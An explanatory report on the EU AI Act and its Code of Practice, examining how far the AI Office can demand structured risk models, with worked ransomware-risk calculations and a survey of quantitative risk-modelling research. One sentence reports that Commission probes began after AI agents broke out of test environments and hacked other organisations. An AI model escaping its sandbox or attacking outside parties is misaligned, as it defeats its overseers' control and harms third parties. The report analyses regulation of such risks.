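# What the EU AI Office can require of AI providers' risk modelling

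## The AI Act, the Code of Practice and the AI Office

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable AI models to assess and reduce the large-scale harm those models could contribute to. Part of the assessment is risk modelling, which means working out how a harm such as a biological attack or a wave of cyberattacks could come about. The companies report their results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. If the Office thinks a risk model is not detailed enough, it might be able to insist on a named method, written assumptions, numbers or a sensitivity analysis (varying the assumptions to see how far the conclusion moves), or it might have to accept a few paragraphs of prose about what could go wrong. Most of the companies concerned have signed a code of practice that commits them to using "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling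 methods", but the code doesn't specify any.

### Which models the rules cover

A general-purpose AI model, such as the model behind a chatbot, can perform many different tasks, and developers can build it into many different products. The Act calls any company that places such a model on the EU market a "provider". Providers have to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training material. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists further duties for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk: evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating its risks, attacking it in tests to find weaknesses, reporting serious incidents to the Commission, and protecting it against theft and misuse.

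Article 3(65) of the Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the chain of businesses that build on the model. Recital 111 describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This standard rises as the most advanced models improve, so a model that meets it one year may fall short two years later.

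The European Commission's *Article 51* (official online text as of 27 July 2026) gives two ways into the class. A model belongs to it if technical tests show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it judges equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has high-impact capabilities. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and the total roughly measures the computing used in training. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a provider above the threshold can contest the presumption by showing, from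 the model's capabilities, that it presents no systemic risk. The Commission can also amend the threshold, and Article 52 obliges it to publish a list of the models in the class and keep it up to date.

Few companies are involved, though the threshold alone doesn't give an exact number. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, at one point counted 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated to be above the threshold, but several can come from the same company. In a statement that appears with the code of practice's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who drafted the code assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties. They gave as examples OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the leading models of mid-2025. They also warned that the threshold was becoming outdated.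 Estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass it within a few years, most of them far from the frontier, and the drafters asked the Commission to raise it or to make the presumption easier to contest. If their assumption about numbers holds, the AI Office is reading files from perhaps a dozen companies and can compare them all.

### The AI Office

The AI Office is a department of the European Commission, not a separate agency. The Commission decision that created it placed it inside the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, under that directorate's annual management plan and the Commission's internal procedures. The powers in the Act belong to the Commission, which acts "through" the Office (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Office's staff read a provider's reports, ask questions and hold meetings, but the Commission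 makes any formal decision against the provider.

The European Commission's *European AI Office* describes an organisation with six units, several of which promote AI, including those for robotics, health and "societal good". The two that bear on risk modelling are Regulation and Compliance, and AI Safety. The AI Safety unit examines how providers of the most advanced models manage dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The two units employed 71 people in total in August 2026, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts across them during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Safety unit had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, as Agence Europe's *40 of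 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports.

The drafters of the code thought the AI Office needed more staff. In July 2025 they backed a proposal to bring the safety unit alone to 100 people, a size it would not reach even if every post planned for 2027 went to it. They also wrote that the Office's staff were excellent but always working to urgent deadlines, and that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI. Without someone doing that job, the Office will find it hard to tell a provider that its risk modelling methods have fallen behind the state of the art.

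The Commission has since brought in outside experts. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that the 60-member Scientific Panel had held its first meeting and that the Office's new Lead Scientific Adviser is Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the safety and verification of AI-enabled systems.

### The Code of Practice and who signed it

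The duties in the Act are short and general, so the Commission appointed independent experts to write the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and give providers more specific guidance. Thirteen experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, small businesses, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups, according to Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The work took nine months and went through three drafts. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* notes that the Code missed its planned date in May 2025. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025.

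Two of the Code of Practice's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The third, the Safety and Security Chapter ("the Code" for short), covers risk modelling and applies only to providers whose models have systemic risk. Its title page lists nine chairs and vice-chairs (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the three working groups.

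Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that providers can adequately demonstrate compliance with the Act by signing and following the Code. Signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty than providers that demonstrate compliance by other means. They also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that is meant to keep their application of the Code consistent.

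On 1 August 2025 the Commission announced the first 26 signatories of the code, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small firms that may never train a model in the top class, so the safety chapter may have no practical effect on them.

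Meta has not signed the Code, although The Star named it in July 2025 among the companies the new rules would affect. If Meta provides a model with systemic risk, it has the same duties under the Act as other providers of such models, but it must show by other means that it meets them, and the AI Office cannot hold it to the Code's commitments. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. It is therefore in the same position as OpenAI and Google on risk modelling, but must find its own way to comply on transparency and copyright. The European Commission says that "most of the relevant providers" have signed.

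A signatory has to identify the systemic risks that its model poses. The Code lists four specified systemic risks that every signatory must examine for every model in the class. The first is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, which includes making it much easier for a malicious person to obtain or use such weapons. The second is loss of control, which covers cases in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The third is cyber offence, which means enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems, for example on critical infrastructure. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which is the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. Each signatory must also look for further risks itself, such as risks to fundamental rights.

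For each risk, the provider then describes scenarios in which it might occur, models the pathways to harm, estimates the probability and severity of the harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The provider records the results in a Model Report, which the AI Office receives when the model goes on the market. The AI Office would normally learn from this report if the risk modelling was superficial.

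### Duties from 2025, powers from 2026

The duties of general-purpose model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. During that year the AI Office collected information and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, meetings at which its staff and a provider go over how the provider assesses and mitigates risk. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained its enforcement powers, which include demanding documents, testing models, ordering measures and imposing fines, though it says the dialogues are still its "first tool of choice".

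According to the European Commission, the Act applies only from 2 August 2027 to models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025. Leading providers replace their best models so often that this delay now covers mainly older ones.

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but not enforcement against providers of general-purpose models. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the enforcement powers were due to begin. High-risk systems are those for sensitive uses such as hiring or law enforcement. The term is easy to confuse with "systemic risk", which belongs to a separate part of the Act. The rules for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 where the system is part of a regulated product. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators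 hurried the package through to move these deadlines before the original date arrived.

The Commission has begun to use its powers. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic by 6 December 2026 and was reportedly preparing formal investigations. Both cases began with incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations, rather than with a reviewer's dissatisfaction with a risk model.

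### A narrative and a structured risk model

Structure is a better guide than length to whether a risk model is thin. A narrative describes in prose how harm could occur, while a structured risk model sets out its steps, links, inputs and assumptions so that another person can check them.

In a hypothetical cyber offence case, a provider is considering whether criminals could use its model to shut down hospitals and demand a ransom. It might write in a narrative that a criminal group with modest skills could ask the model for help in finding and exploiting weaknesses in hospital software, and that a successful attack could delay treatment and endanger patients, but that such attacks remain difficult and the provider's safeguards make this outcome unlikely. All of that may be true, but a reader who doubts the word "unlikely" cannot check it, because the narrative does not show which difficulty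 is supposed to stop the group or how the provider knows that it would.

A structured model of the same risk would break the attack into steps and record what lies behind the judgement at each:

| Step in the attack | What the AI model adds | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a weakness in hospital software | Much of what a specialist would do | Tests on unfamiliar software | Hospitals are slow to install fixes |
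| Turn the weakness into a working attack | Some help, but novices usually still fail | A trial with novices | The group cannot hire an expert |
| Spread through the hospital's network | Unknown | None | Existing defences hold |
| Keep systems down until treatment suffers | Little | Records of earlier attacks | Staff can fall back on paper |

In this risk model, the group has to get through every step, so a firm barrier at any of them is enough to stop it. The provider still concludes that the harm is unlikely, but a reader can now see that this conclusion rests mostly on novices failing to build a working attack, which in turn depends on the group having no expert to call on. Criminal groups do hire experts, so a reviewer at the AI Office could ask the provider to drop that assumption and say whether the harm is still unlikely. This would be a qualitative sensitivity analysis. The reviewer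 could also ask why nobody has tested whether the AI model helps an attacker spread through a network.

With a table like this, a reviewer who disagrees can point to a specific cell, and the provider has to justify it. The table can still be wrong. A provider can fill in the cells as carelessly as it can write a paragraph, and it may leave out a route that a real attacker would take or treat a weak test as strong evidence.

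## What the Act and the Code say about risk modelling

Article 55 of the AI Act lists the duties of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and it doesn't mention risk modelling. If a provider sent the AI Office only the narrative version of the hospital attack, a reviewer would therefore have little basis in the Act itself for objecting. The requirement to model risks comes from the Code, which providers sign voluntarily, so what the Office can insist on is limited by both the Code's wording and its legal force.

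### Article 55

In the Future of Life Institute's copy of *Article 55*, point (b) of the first paragraph requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". Point (a) is more specific and covers model evaluation, which means testing what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Providers must evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and carry out and document adversarial testing.

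In the Act, "state of the art" qualifies evaluations but not the rest of risk assessment. A provider's lawyer would argue that, because the legislators used the phrase in point (a) and left it out of point (b), they presumably meant to let providers choose how to assess risk, as long as they do assess it.

That is the more natural reading, but point (b) still imposes some duties under it. The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, so a provider that describes a harm without taking a view on its likelihood has not assessed a risk in the Act's sense. Because point (b) refers to sources, the provider must also examine what in the model or its surroundings could cause the harm. The Commission could plausibly rely on point (b) alone against a provider that had done neither, but it would struggle to derive a duty to perform a sensitivity analysis from those few words.

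### Measure 3.3 and the measures around it

Commitment 3 of the Code covers systemic risk analysis. For each risk it has identified, a signatory must gather background information, evaluate the AI model, model the risk, estimate the risk and monitor the AI model after release. Measure 3.3 covers risk modelling. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, it is a one-sentence instruction to model the risk, followed by three conditions.

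The commitment applies to each risk separately, so a signatory has to model at least the four specified systemic risks. A general account of how people might misuse advanced AI would not be enough.

The first condition is to "use at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods". It concerns methods rather than results, so a signatory can meet it and still reach a mistaken conclusion, and a correct guess does not satisfy it. The European Commission (2025) describes the chapter as outlining "concrete state-of-the-art practices" for managing systemic risks, but Measure 3.3 gives no examples of risk modelling methods. The other four measures in Commitment 3 all give examples: eight ways of gathering background information, a similar number of evaluation methods, three sample formats for a risk estimate and eleven methods of monitoring.

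Signatories must also build on the scenarios they developed under Measure 2.2. That measure requires the scenarios to be "appropriate", including in their number and level of detail. If a provider's only cyber scenario involves novices, a risk model built on it can satisfy the wording of Measure 3.3 and still miss a criminal group that hires an expert. The reviewer would have to challenge the scenario rather than the risk model. A narrow scenario can also weaken testing, because the Code requires signatories to match the skills of the attackers in their scenarios when they try to draw out an AI model's full capabilities.

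The last condition is to take into account at least the information gathered while identifying and analysing the risk. This includes evaluation results, reports of incidents and near misses, and an analysis of where the risk comes from. The Code lists the balance between attackers and defenders as one source of risk, including the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors. In the hospital example, the assumption that the group cannot hire an expert is a claim about the attackers' capacity. A provider that had never looked at how ransomware groups recruit would have trouble showing that it took this into account. However, a provider may consider evidence and then discount it, and the condition sets no standard for how good its reasons must be.

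In a separate step, under Measure 3.4, Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of the harm, again with at least state-of-the-art methods. They may express the estimate in numbers, words or both. The Code's examples include a one-word score such as "moderate", a matrix that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact, and ranges of percentages and euros.

So the provider in the hospital case may write "unlikely", and the AI Office cannot reject the estimate merely because it lacks a number. The provider would probably win even if the Office argued that the best estimation methods are now quantitative. The Office could make that argument because the state-of-the-art requirement applies to the method, while the freedom of choice applies to the format. But it would be using a general phrase to take away an option that the same measure expressly grants. The Office would have a stronger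 case if it asked how the provider arrived at "unlikely".

### What the definitions add

The Code's glossary defines systemic risk modelling as a "structured process" for specifying the pathways through which a risk from a model might materialise. It notes that people often call this threat modelling, a term the Code avoids because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

The word "pathways" excludes the thinnest narratives, so a list of terrible outcomes is not a risk model under this definition, and neither is a set of test scores. "Structured" helps the AI Office less, because it describes the process and not the resulting document. A provider could hold well-organised workshops and write them up in three paragraphs. It would still have to specify the pathways, and it's hard to see how it could do that without making the steps clear to a reader. A reviewer can therefore probably use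 the definition to require a sequence of steps, but can't use it to require the columns for evidence and assumptions in the hospital table.

Three more definitions set the level of effort:

| Term | Meaning in the Code | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | The methods that providers of these models accept as best at a given time | One way of being "appropriate" |
| State of the art | The forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice | Risk modelling, risk estimation, model evaluations |
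| Appropriate | Suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative | Scenarios, safety margins, safety mitigations |

A signatory that copied the risk modelling of every other leading provider would therefore follow best practice but, by definition, fall short of Measure 3.3. It might well satisfy Measure 2.2, since best practice can be enough for scenarios. The standard is then lower for the scenarios than for the modelling based on them, which is odd.

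The definitions also mean that the requirement changes over time. Once all the providers accept an advanced method as the best available, it becomes best practice, and signatories have to look beyond it. On a strict reading, they could not meet this duty whenever nothing better existed yet. A court would be unlikely to read it so strictly, but what the duty requires still depends heavily on who identifies the forefront and how, and the glossary leaves both open.

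### The stricter rules for model evaluations

For model evaluations, Appendix 3 of the Code requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts. Internal validity means the result is accurate in the test setting. According to the glossary, this can be shown, for example, by using large enough samples, measuring statistical significance, and repeating an evaluation while varying its parts. External validity means the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Reproducibility means the same data, code and conditions give consistent results.

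The appendix also lets evaluators show their expertise with, for example, a doctorate, a published evaluation method or three years of relevant work, and it treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Independent external evaluators must also assess the model, unless it is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process or the provider has searched properly and failed to appoint anyone qualified.

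The Code has no such list for risk models. A signatory does not have to show that a different team would reach similar pathways from the same evidence, give its risk modellers a minimum amount of time, or ask an outsider to read their work. The Code mentions repeating an evaluation under different conditions, but not the similar practice of varying a risk model's assumptions.

The Code therefore closely regulates the evidence in the hospital table but hardly regulates the assumptions. If the provider uses its trial with novices as a model evaluation, the trial needs enough participants and a realistic setting. But the assumption that the group cannot hire an expert doesn't have to meet any named standard.

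A provider would argue that the drafters could have written quality criteria for risk models and chose not to. It could add that when signatories forecast how soon they will have a more dangerous model, Measure 1.1 expressly requires them to justify the forecast with its "underlying assumptions and uncertainties", words that don't appear in Measure 3.3. This is a fair argument against automatically applying the three criteria in Appendix 3 to risk models, but it doesn't follow that a risk model can be of any quality. If the leading risk modellers write down their assumptions and test them, a method that omits this is not at the forefront. But the Office would need evidence from outside the Code to establish what the leading modellers do, whereas it can challenge a badly run evaluation by citing the appendix.

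The Office can also seek something like a sensitivity analysis indirectly. Measure 4.1 requires signatories to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin must allow for uncertainties in their risk assessment. The Office can ask a provider to explain why its margin is wide enough, without claiming that the Code requires a sensitivity analysis by name. A provider that has never varied its assumptions will find it difficult to justify its margin.

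### What the drafters took out

Earlier drafts of the Code contained some of the missing detail. The first, which CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* dates to 14 November 2024, did not use the term "risk modelling" in its measure on methods, but it was stricter than the final Code in one respect. As published by the European Commission, the first draft required signatories to identify the pathways to each risk and the probability that the risk would materialise through them, whereas the final Code requires a probability only for the risk itself. A provider would have had to consider how likely each pathway was, which makes it harder to concentrate on an implausible pathway and ignore a likely one.

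The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) introduced risk modelling as an example of a rigorous method. It defined a pathway as a series of connected events, conditions or factors that lead to the risk, and it also required signatories to identify the sources of the risk. Methods had to be state of the art, and the draft suggested taking them from published standards, above all European harmonised ones, or from accepted good practice in risk management. A reviewer could have used that suggestion to bring in methods from other industries. But the draft was already less strict about modelling than testing. It proposed numerical targets for evaluations, such as having 80 percent of those used for the highest risk tier meet the state of the art, but none for risk modelling. The stated reason was to avoid "an overly fixed process".

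The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) made risk modelling optional. Signatories could use it as one method of developing scenarios, and a note from the drafters confirmed that it was "not mandatory". However, the rules on scenarios and estimates were at their strictest in this draft. Signatories had to develop at least one scenario for each risk, set out its pathways and sources, and consider foreseeable misuse. They had to give estimates in numbers where possible and appropriate. Subject to exceptions, independent outsiders had to assess the systemic risks before release as well as evaluate the model.

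| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk modelling | Not named | An example of a rigorous method | Optional | Compulsory |
| Pathways | Required, with their probability | Required, with sources | Required in every scenario, with sources | Only in the definition of risk modelling |
| Number of scenarios | No rule | No rule | At least one per risk | "Appropriate" |
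| Numerical estimates | Probability required, format open | Optional | Where possible and appropriate | Optional |
| Basis for the state of the art in risk analysis | None given | Standards or recognised best practice, for example | Industry consensus or AI Office guidance | The forefront, beyond best practice |

The final Code made risk modelling compulsory but removed most of the earlier drafts' guidance on how to do it. A provider could argue that the drafters dropped their earlier preference for numerical estimates, so the AI Office should not reintroduce it as part of the "state of the art". That argument is convincing for numerical estimates, because the text of Measure 3.4 supports it. The Office could reply that the last round of drafting changed modelling from an option to a duty, so a signatory can no longer substitute good evaluations for it.

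The most consequential deletion may be in the glossary's definition of "state of the art". Under the third draft, a method qualified if industry consensus supported it or if the AI Office confirmed it in guidance, so the Office could have settled the question itself. The final definition names nobody, though the recitals keep part of the Office's role.

### How the recitals affect the reading

The Code opens with ten recitals, lettered (a) to (j) in the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025). They guide interpretation but add no duties.

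Under Recital (a), appropriate measures will "often require" at least the state of the art, unless a signatory can conclusively rule out the risk with something less advanced. Measure 3.3 contains no such exception. Together, the two texts might let a provider use a simple analysis where its model plainly cannot contribute to a harm. But "conclusively" is a strict standard, and a provider whose model is among the most capable in the world will rarely be able to use the exception for cyber offence.

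Recital (c), on proportionality, is more useful to providers. The degree of scrutiny and the level of detail in documents and reports should match the risk. Signatories need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate, so a provider that releases a minor update can carry over much of its earlier risk model. But the same principle that may justify only two pages on a remote danger also justifies asking a provider for much more on a severe one.

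Recital (f) is the main obstacle to the AI Office requiring one particular risk modelling method. Under it, a provider's innovation should count as advancing the state of the art if the provider can demonstrate equal or better safety by alternative and more efficient means. The provider still has to demonstrate this, which is difficult for a risk model because nobody can readily compare two methods by their results when the harm has never happened.

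Recital (g) invokes the precautionary principle for risks where the scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. The only specific consequence it states is about identifying risks, so the principle has a weaker effect on modelling. It still implies that a provider should not treat a missing test as evidence of safety. In the hospital table, for example, nobody has tested whether the AI model helps an attacker spread through a network.

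Recital (i) gives the Office the most influence over how the Code is interpreted. Signatories accept that the measures should be interpreted in light of their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act. If the Office published guidance that state-of-the-art risk modelling includes written assumptions and some test of how much they matter, signatories would already have agreed to interpret Measure 3.3 in accordance with it. The Code's chairs and vice-chairs evidently expected such guidance, since in their statement on publication they asked the Office to provide guidance continually as the technology develops. The Office could use guidance to fill out a vague term, but it could not safely use it to contradict a clear one, for example by making numerical estimates compulsory.

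### What signing the Code changes

Until a harmonised standard is published, Article 55(2) lets providers "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance. Compliance with a European harmonised standard gives a provider a presumption of conformity, to the extent that the standard covers the relevant duty. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

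Article 55(2) attaches the presumption of conformity to harmonised standards alone, not to the Code. The Act's recital on the subject, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, likewise says that providers should be able to rely on codes, while compliance with a suitable harmonised standard should grant the presumption. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help providers demonstrate compliance, and ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as the default means of doing so, though not legally binding. Some accounts do extend the presumption to the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act*, for example, said that compliance with the codes would serve as a "presumption of conformity".

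The Code's objectives, as published on the Future of Life Institute's site, state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. This alone does not settle the dispute, since a presumption need not be conclusive either, but it does confirm that the Commission may still ask whether a signatory has really assessed the risk. In practice, the Commission would find it awkward to penalise a provider for faithfully following Measure 3.3, because it has announced that providers can rely on the chapter to comply.

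Codes of practice under Article 56 are meant to contribute to the proper application of the Act (DATUREX, *Art. 56 AI Act*). The AI Office and the AI Board assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. As adopted in 2024, the article also allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" across the EU, according to the Future of Life Institute. Even a code with that status would not acquire the presumption of conformity that Article 55(2) reserves for standards. If no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could have set common rules for carrying out the duties (*Article 56*), and these could have made a standard of risk modelling binding on every provider. The drafters finished in time and the Commission accepted the code, so it did not use this power.

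A breach of Measure 3.3 is therefore probably not, by itself, a breach of the Act. The Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and the Code offers one way to show that they have done so. A signatory that used an outdated modelling method can no longer rely on the Code for that part of its case, but it might still prove that its assessment was adequate, for instance because thorough testing ruled out the capability that every pathway depended on. The Commission would also have to argue that, without proper modelling, the provider had not assessed the risk as Article 55(1)(b) requires.

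That second step will often be short, because a signatory has publicly accepted that modelling is part of assessing systemic risk and will find it hard to argue later that omitting it didn't matter. It is less clear how far a lapse in one measure affects a provider's adherence to the rest of the Code. Article 55(2) refers to providers who "do not adhere" to a code but doesn't specify whether a provider can adhere in part. xAI was able to sign only one of the Code's three chapters, which suggests that the Commission is willing to divide the Code, at least by chapter.

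For a provider that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, the Commission has to assess whether the provider's alternative is "adequate", which Article 55 does not define. The obvious comparison is with what signatories do, so a non-signatory that submitted only a narrative would have to explain why the narrative assesses the risk as well as the modelling its competitors have agreed to carry out. Non-signatories have more freedom over method than signatories, but less certainty about whether the Commission will accept the result.

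## What a structured risk model contains

Providers have to choose their own risk modelling method, whether or not they have signed the Code, and recent research offers several. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into two parts. Scenario building sets out the causal steps that lead from a hazard, such as a model's skill at finding flaws in software, to a harm. Risk estimation gives the scenario a likelihood and a severity. The paper uses "risk modelling" for both parts together, whereas the Code puts them in separate measures, 3.3 and 3.4.

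Touzet and colleagues argue that a scenario and an estimate are each of little use alone. Estimates made without a scenario tend to cover whatever was easy to measure, and people need estimates to weigh one risk against another. The paper also explains why dangerous-capability test scores and safety cases, which are more familiar, can't replace a risk model. A test score is only an input, because it leaves out who would attack, whom and how. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting, need not cover every route to harm or estimate how likely each one is.

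Many of the tools come from older industries. A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An event tree starts from a first event, such as a break-in, and branches forward into the possible outcomes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both to a 1975 study of reactor accidents by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It adds that engineers can list in advance most of the ways a reactor might fail, but that nobody can do this for an AI model with thousands of uses.

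### A worked example

Suppose a provider is worried about ransomware attacks on ports, in which criminals encrypt a port's files and demand money to restore them. The provider divides an attack into three steps: breaking into the port's network, reaching the computers that control the cranes, and keeping those computers out of action for days. All figures in this example are fictional.

| | Without the AI model | With the AI model |
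|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 50 | 80 |
| Chance of breaking in | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance of reaching the crane controls | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Chance of keeping them down for days | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harm per successful attack | €20 million | €20 million |
| Expected harm a year | €60 million | €160 million |

An attack succeeds only if every step succeeds, so the provider multiplies the three steps' probabilities. Without the AI model, 6% of 50 attempts a year succeed (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5), which makes three successful attacks and €60 million of harm. With the AI model, 10% of 80 attempts succeed, which makes eight successful attacks and €160 million of harm. The extra attempts account for almost as much of the increase as the higher chance of success at the second step.

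The provider has decided to accept up to €200 million of expected harm a year, so the AI model passes. But the figure of 80 attempts is an estimate. If anything from 50 to 150 is plausible, the expected harm runs from €100 million to €300 million. The chance at the second step is also uncertain, and a range of 0.35 to 0.70 gives €112 million to €224 million. Either input alone can push the result over the limit. If both are at the top of their ranges, the expected harm is €420 million.

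This is the simplest form of sensitivity analysis. It also shows that the verdict changes at 100 attempts a year, or at a chance of 0.625 at the second step. A reviewer at the AI Office can't know how many attempts there will be either, but can ask why the provider is confident that there will be fewer than 100.

In a narrative, the provider might have written that its AI model could help criminals move through a port's network and might encourage more of them to try, but that most attacks would still fail and the risk was acceptable. Each of these statements is consistent with the table, in which 90% of attempts fail. But readers of the narrative would not have seen how close the result is to the limit, or how much it depends on the number of attempts, which the provider has only guessed. They also would not have seen the assumption, easy to miss even in the table, that the AI model doesn't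 help criminals break in.

Varying one number at a time does not reveal every weakness, however. The provider has multiplied the average chances as if success at one step were unrelated to success at the next. Suppose that half of the 80 attempts come from skilled gangs, whose chances at the three steps are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, and half from unskilled gangs, whose chance is 0.2 at each. The averages are still 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, as in the table. But the skilled gangs succeed in 38% of their attempts and the unskilled ones in less than 1%, so almost 20% of all attempts succeed. The expected harm is then about €314 million, far above the limit.

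The provider can correct for this by estimating the chance of success at each step only for the attackers who got through the previous one. Most of those who have broken in are skilled, so the chance is 0.65 at the second step and about 0.75 at the third.

### The six-step scenario method

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a fuller version of this calculation. It was written by researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that specialises in AI risk management. They and outside cybersecurity researchers also applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The table covers one of the nine, a ransomware attack on small and medium-sized firms.

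| Step | What the modeller does | In the ransomware model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose scenarios | Combines types of attacker, target and attack, and keeps a representative few | Gangs of about ten professionals exploit a flaw in a public web application |
| 2. Build the model | Separates the number of attackers, their attempts, the chance of success at each step and the damage | Nine steps that can fail, from getting in to encrypting the files |
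| 3. Estimate the baseline | Uses past data to work out the risk without AI | 10 gangs, 200 attacks each a year, 6.4% success, $0.8 million of damage |
| 4. Choose indicators | Picks test results that bear on each input | Two sets of 40 hacking tasks |
| 5. Estimate the uplift | Asks experts how much AI of a given ability would change each input | Nine human experts, and simulated ones |
| 6. Combine | Draws values from the experts' ranges many times and builds up a distribution of results | 100,000 draws from the simulated experts' estimates |

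The first step, choosing which scenarios to model, limits which risks the later steps can find. Murray and colleagues' categories for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations of attacker, target and attack, which is far too many to model. They prioritise attacks that have been common in the past, and acknowledge that this could miss a new kind of attacker using a new kind of attack. They argue that novel attacks will probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That is reasonable for ordinary crime, but less so for the large-scale harms the Act addresses.

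The cyber report breaks each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics. In the ransomware model, each of the nine steps has at least a 50% chance of success, but only 6.4% of attacks succeed at all nine. Multiplying this rate by the number of gangs, the number of attacks per gang and the damage per successful attack gives a baseline of $102 million in damage a year.

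The researchers explain where each of these figures comes from, so a reader can replace one and see how the result changes. For example, they assume that 30% of victims pay the ransom, based on data from two companies that track ransomware payments. They also cite a survey in which 56% paid and got their data back, but they suspect that its respondents were describing their worst incidents. Using 56% instead would raise the model's estimate of damage per attack from about $815,000 to $958,000.

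One small experiment suggests that reviewers can catch errors in a model laid out like this. Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of twelve probability estimates, along with their written justifications, and sent all twelve to a cybersecurity expert for review. The expert objected to all three falsified estimates. A test with one reviewer doesn't prove much, but it would be difficult to run such a test on a narrative.

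Estimating the uplift, the increase in risk from attackers using AI, takes the most work. The researchers name a hacking task and ask how likely a gang with full access to an AI model would be to succeed at a given step of the attack if that task were the hardest the AI model could reliably solve. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again. The ransomware risk model required 50 estimates from each expert, and a single risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

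Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts and recruited nine, who had time for only one of the nine scenarios. For the others, the researchers instructed Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. A provider that did the same would need fewer human experts, but it would be using an AI model to judge how dangerous AI models are. In the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. As a result, the human experts put the overall increase in risk much higher, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

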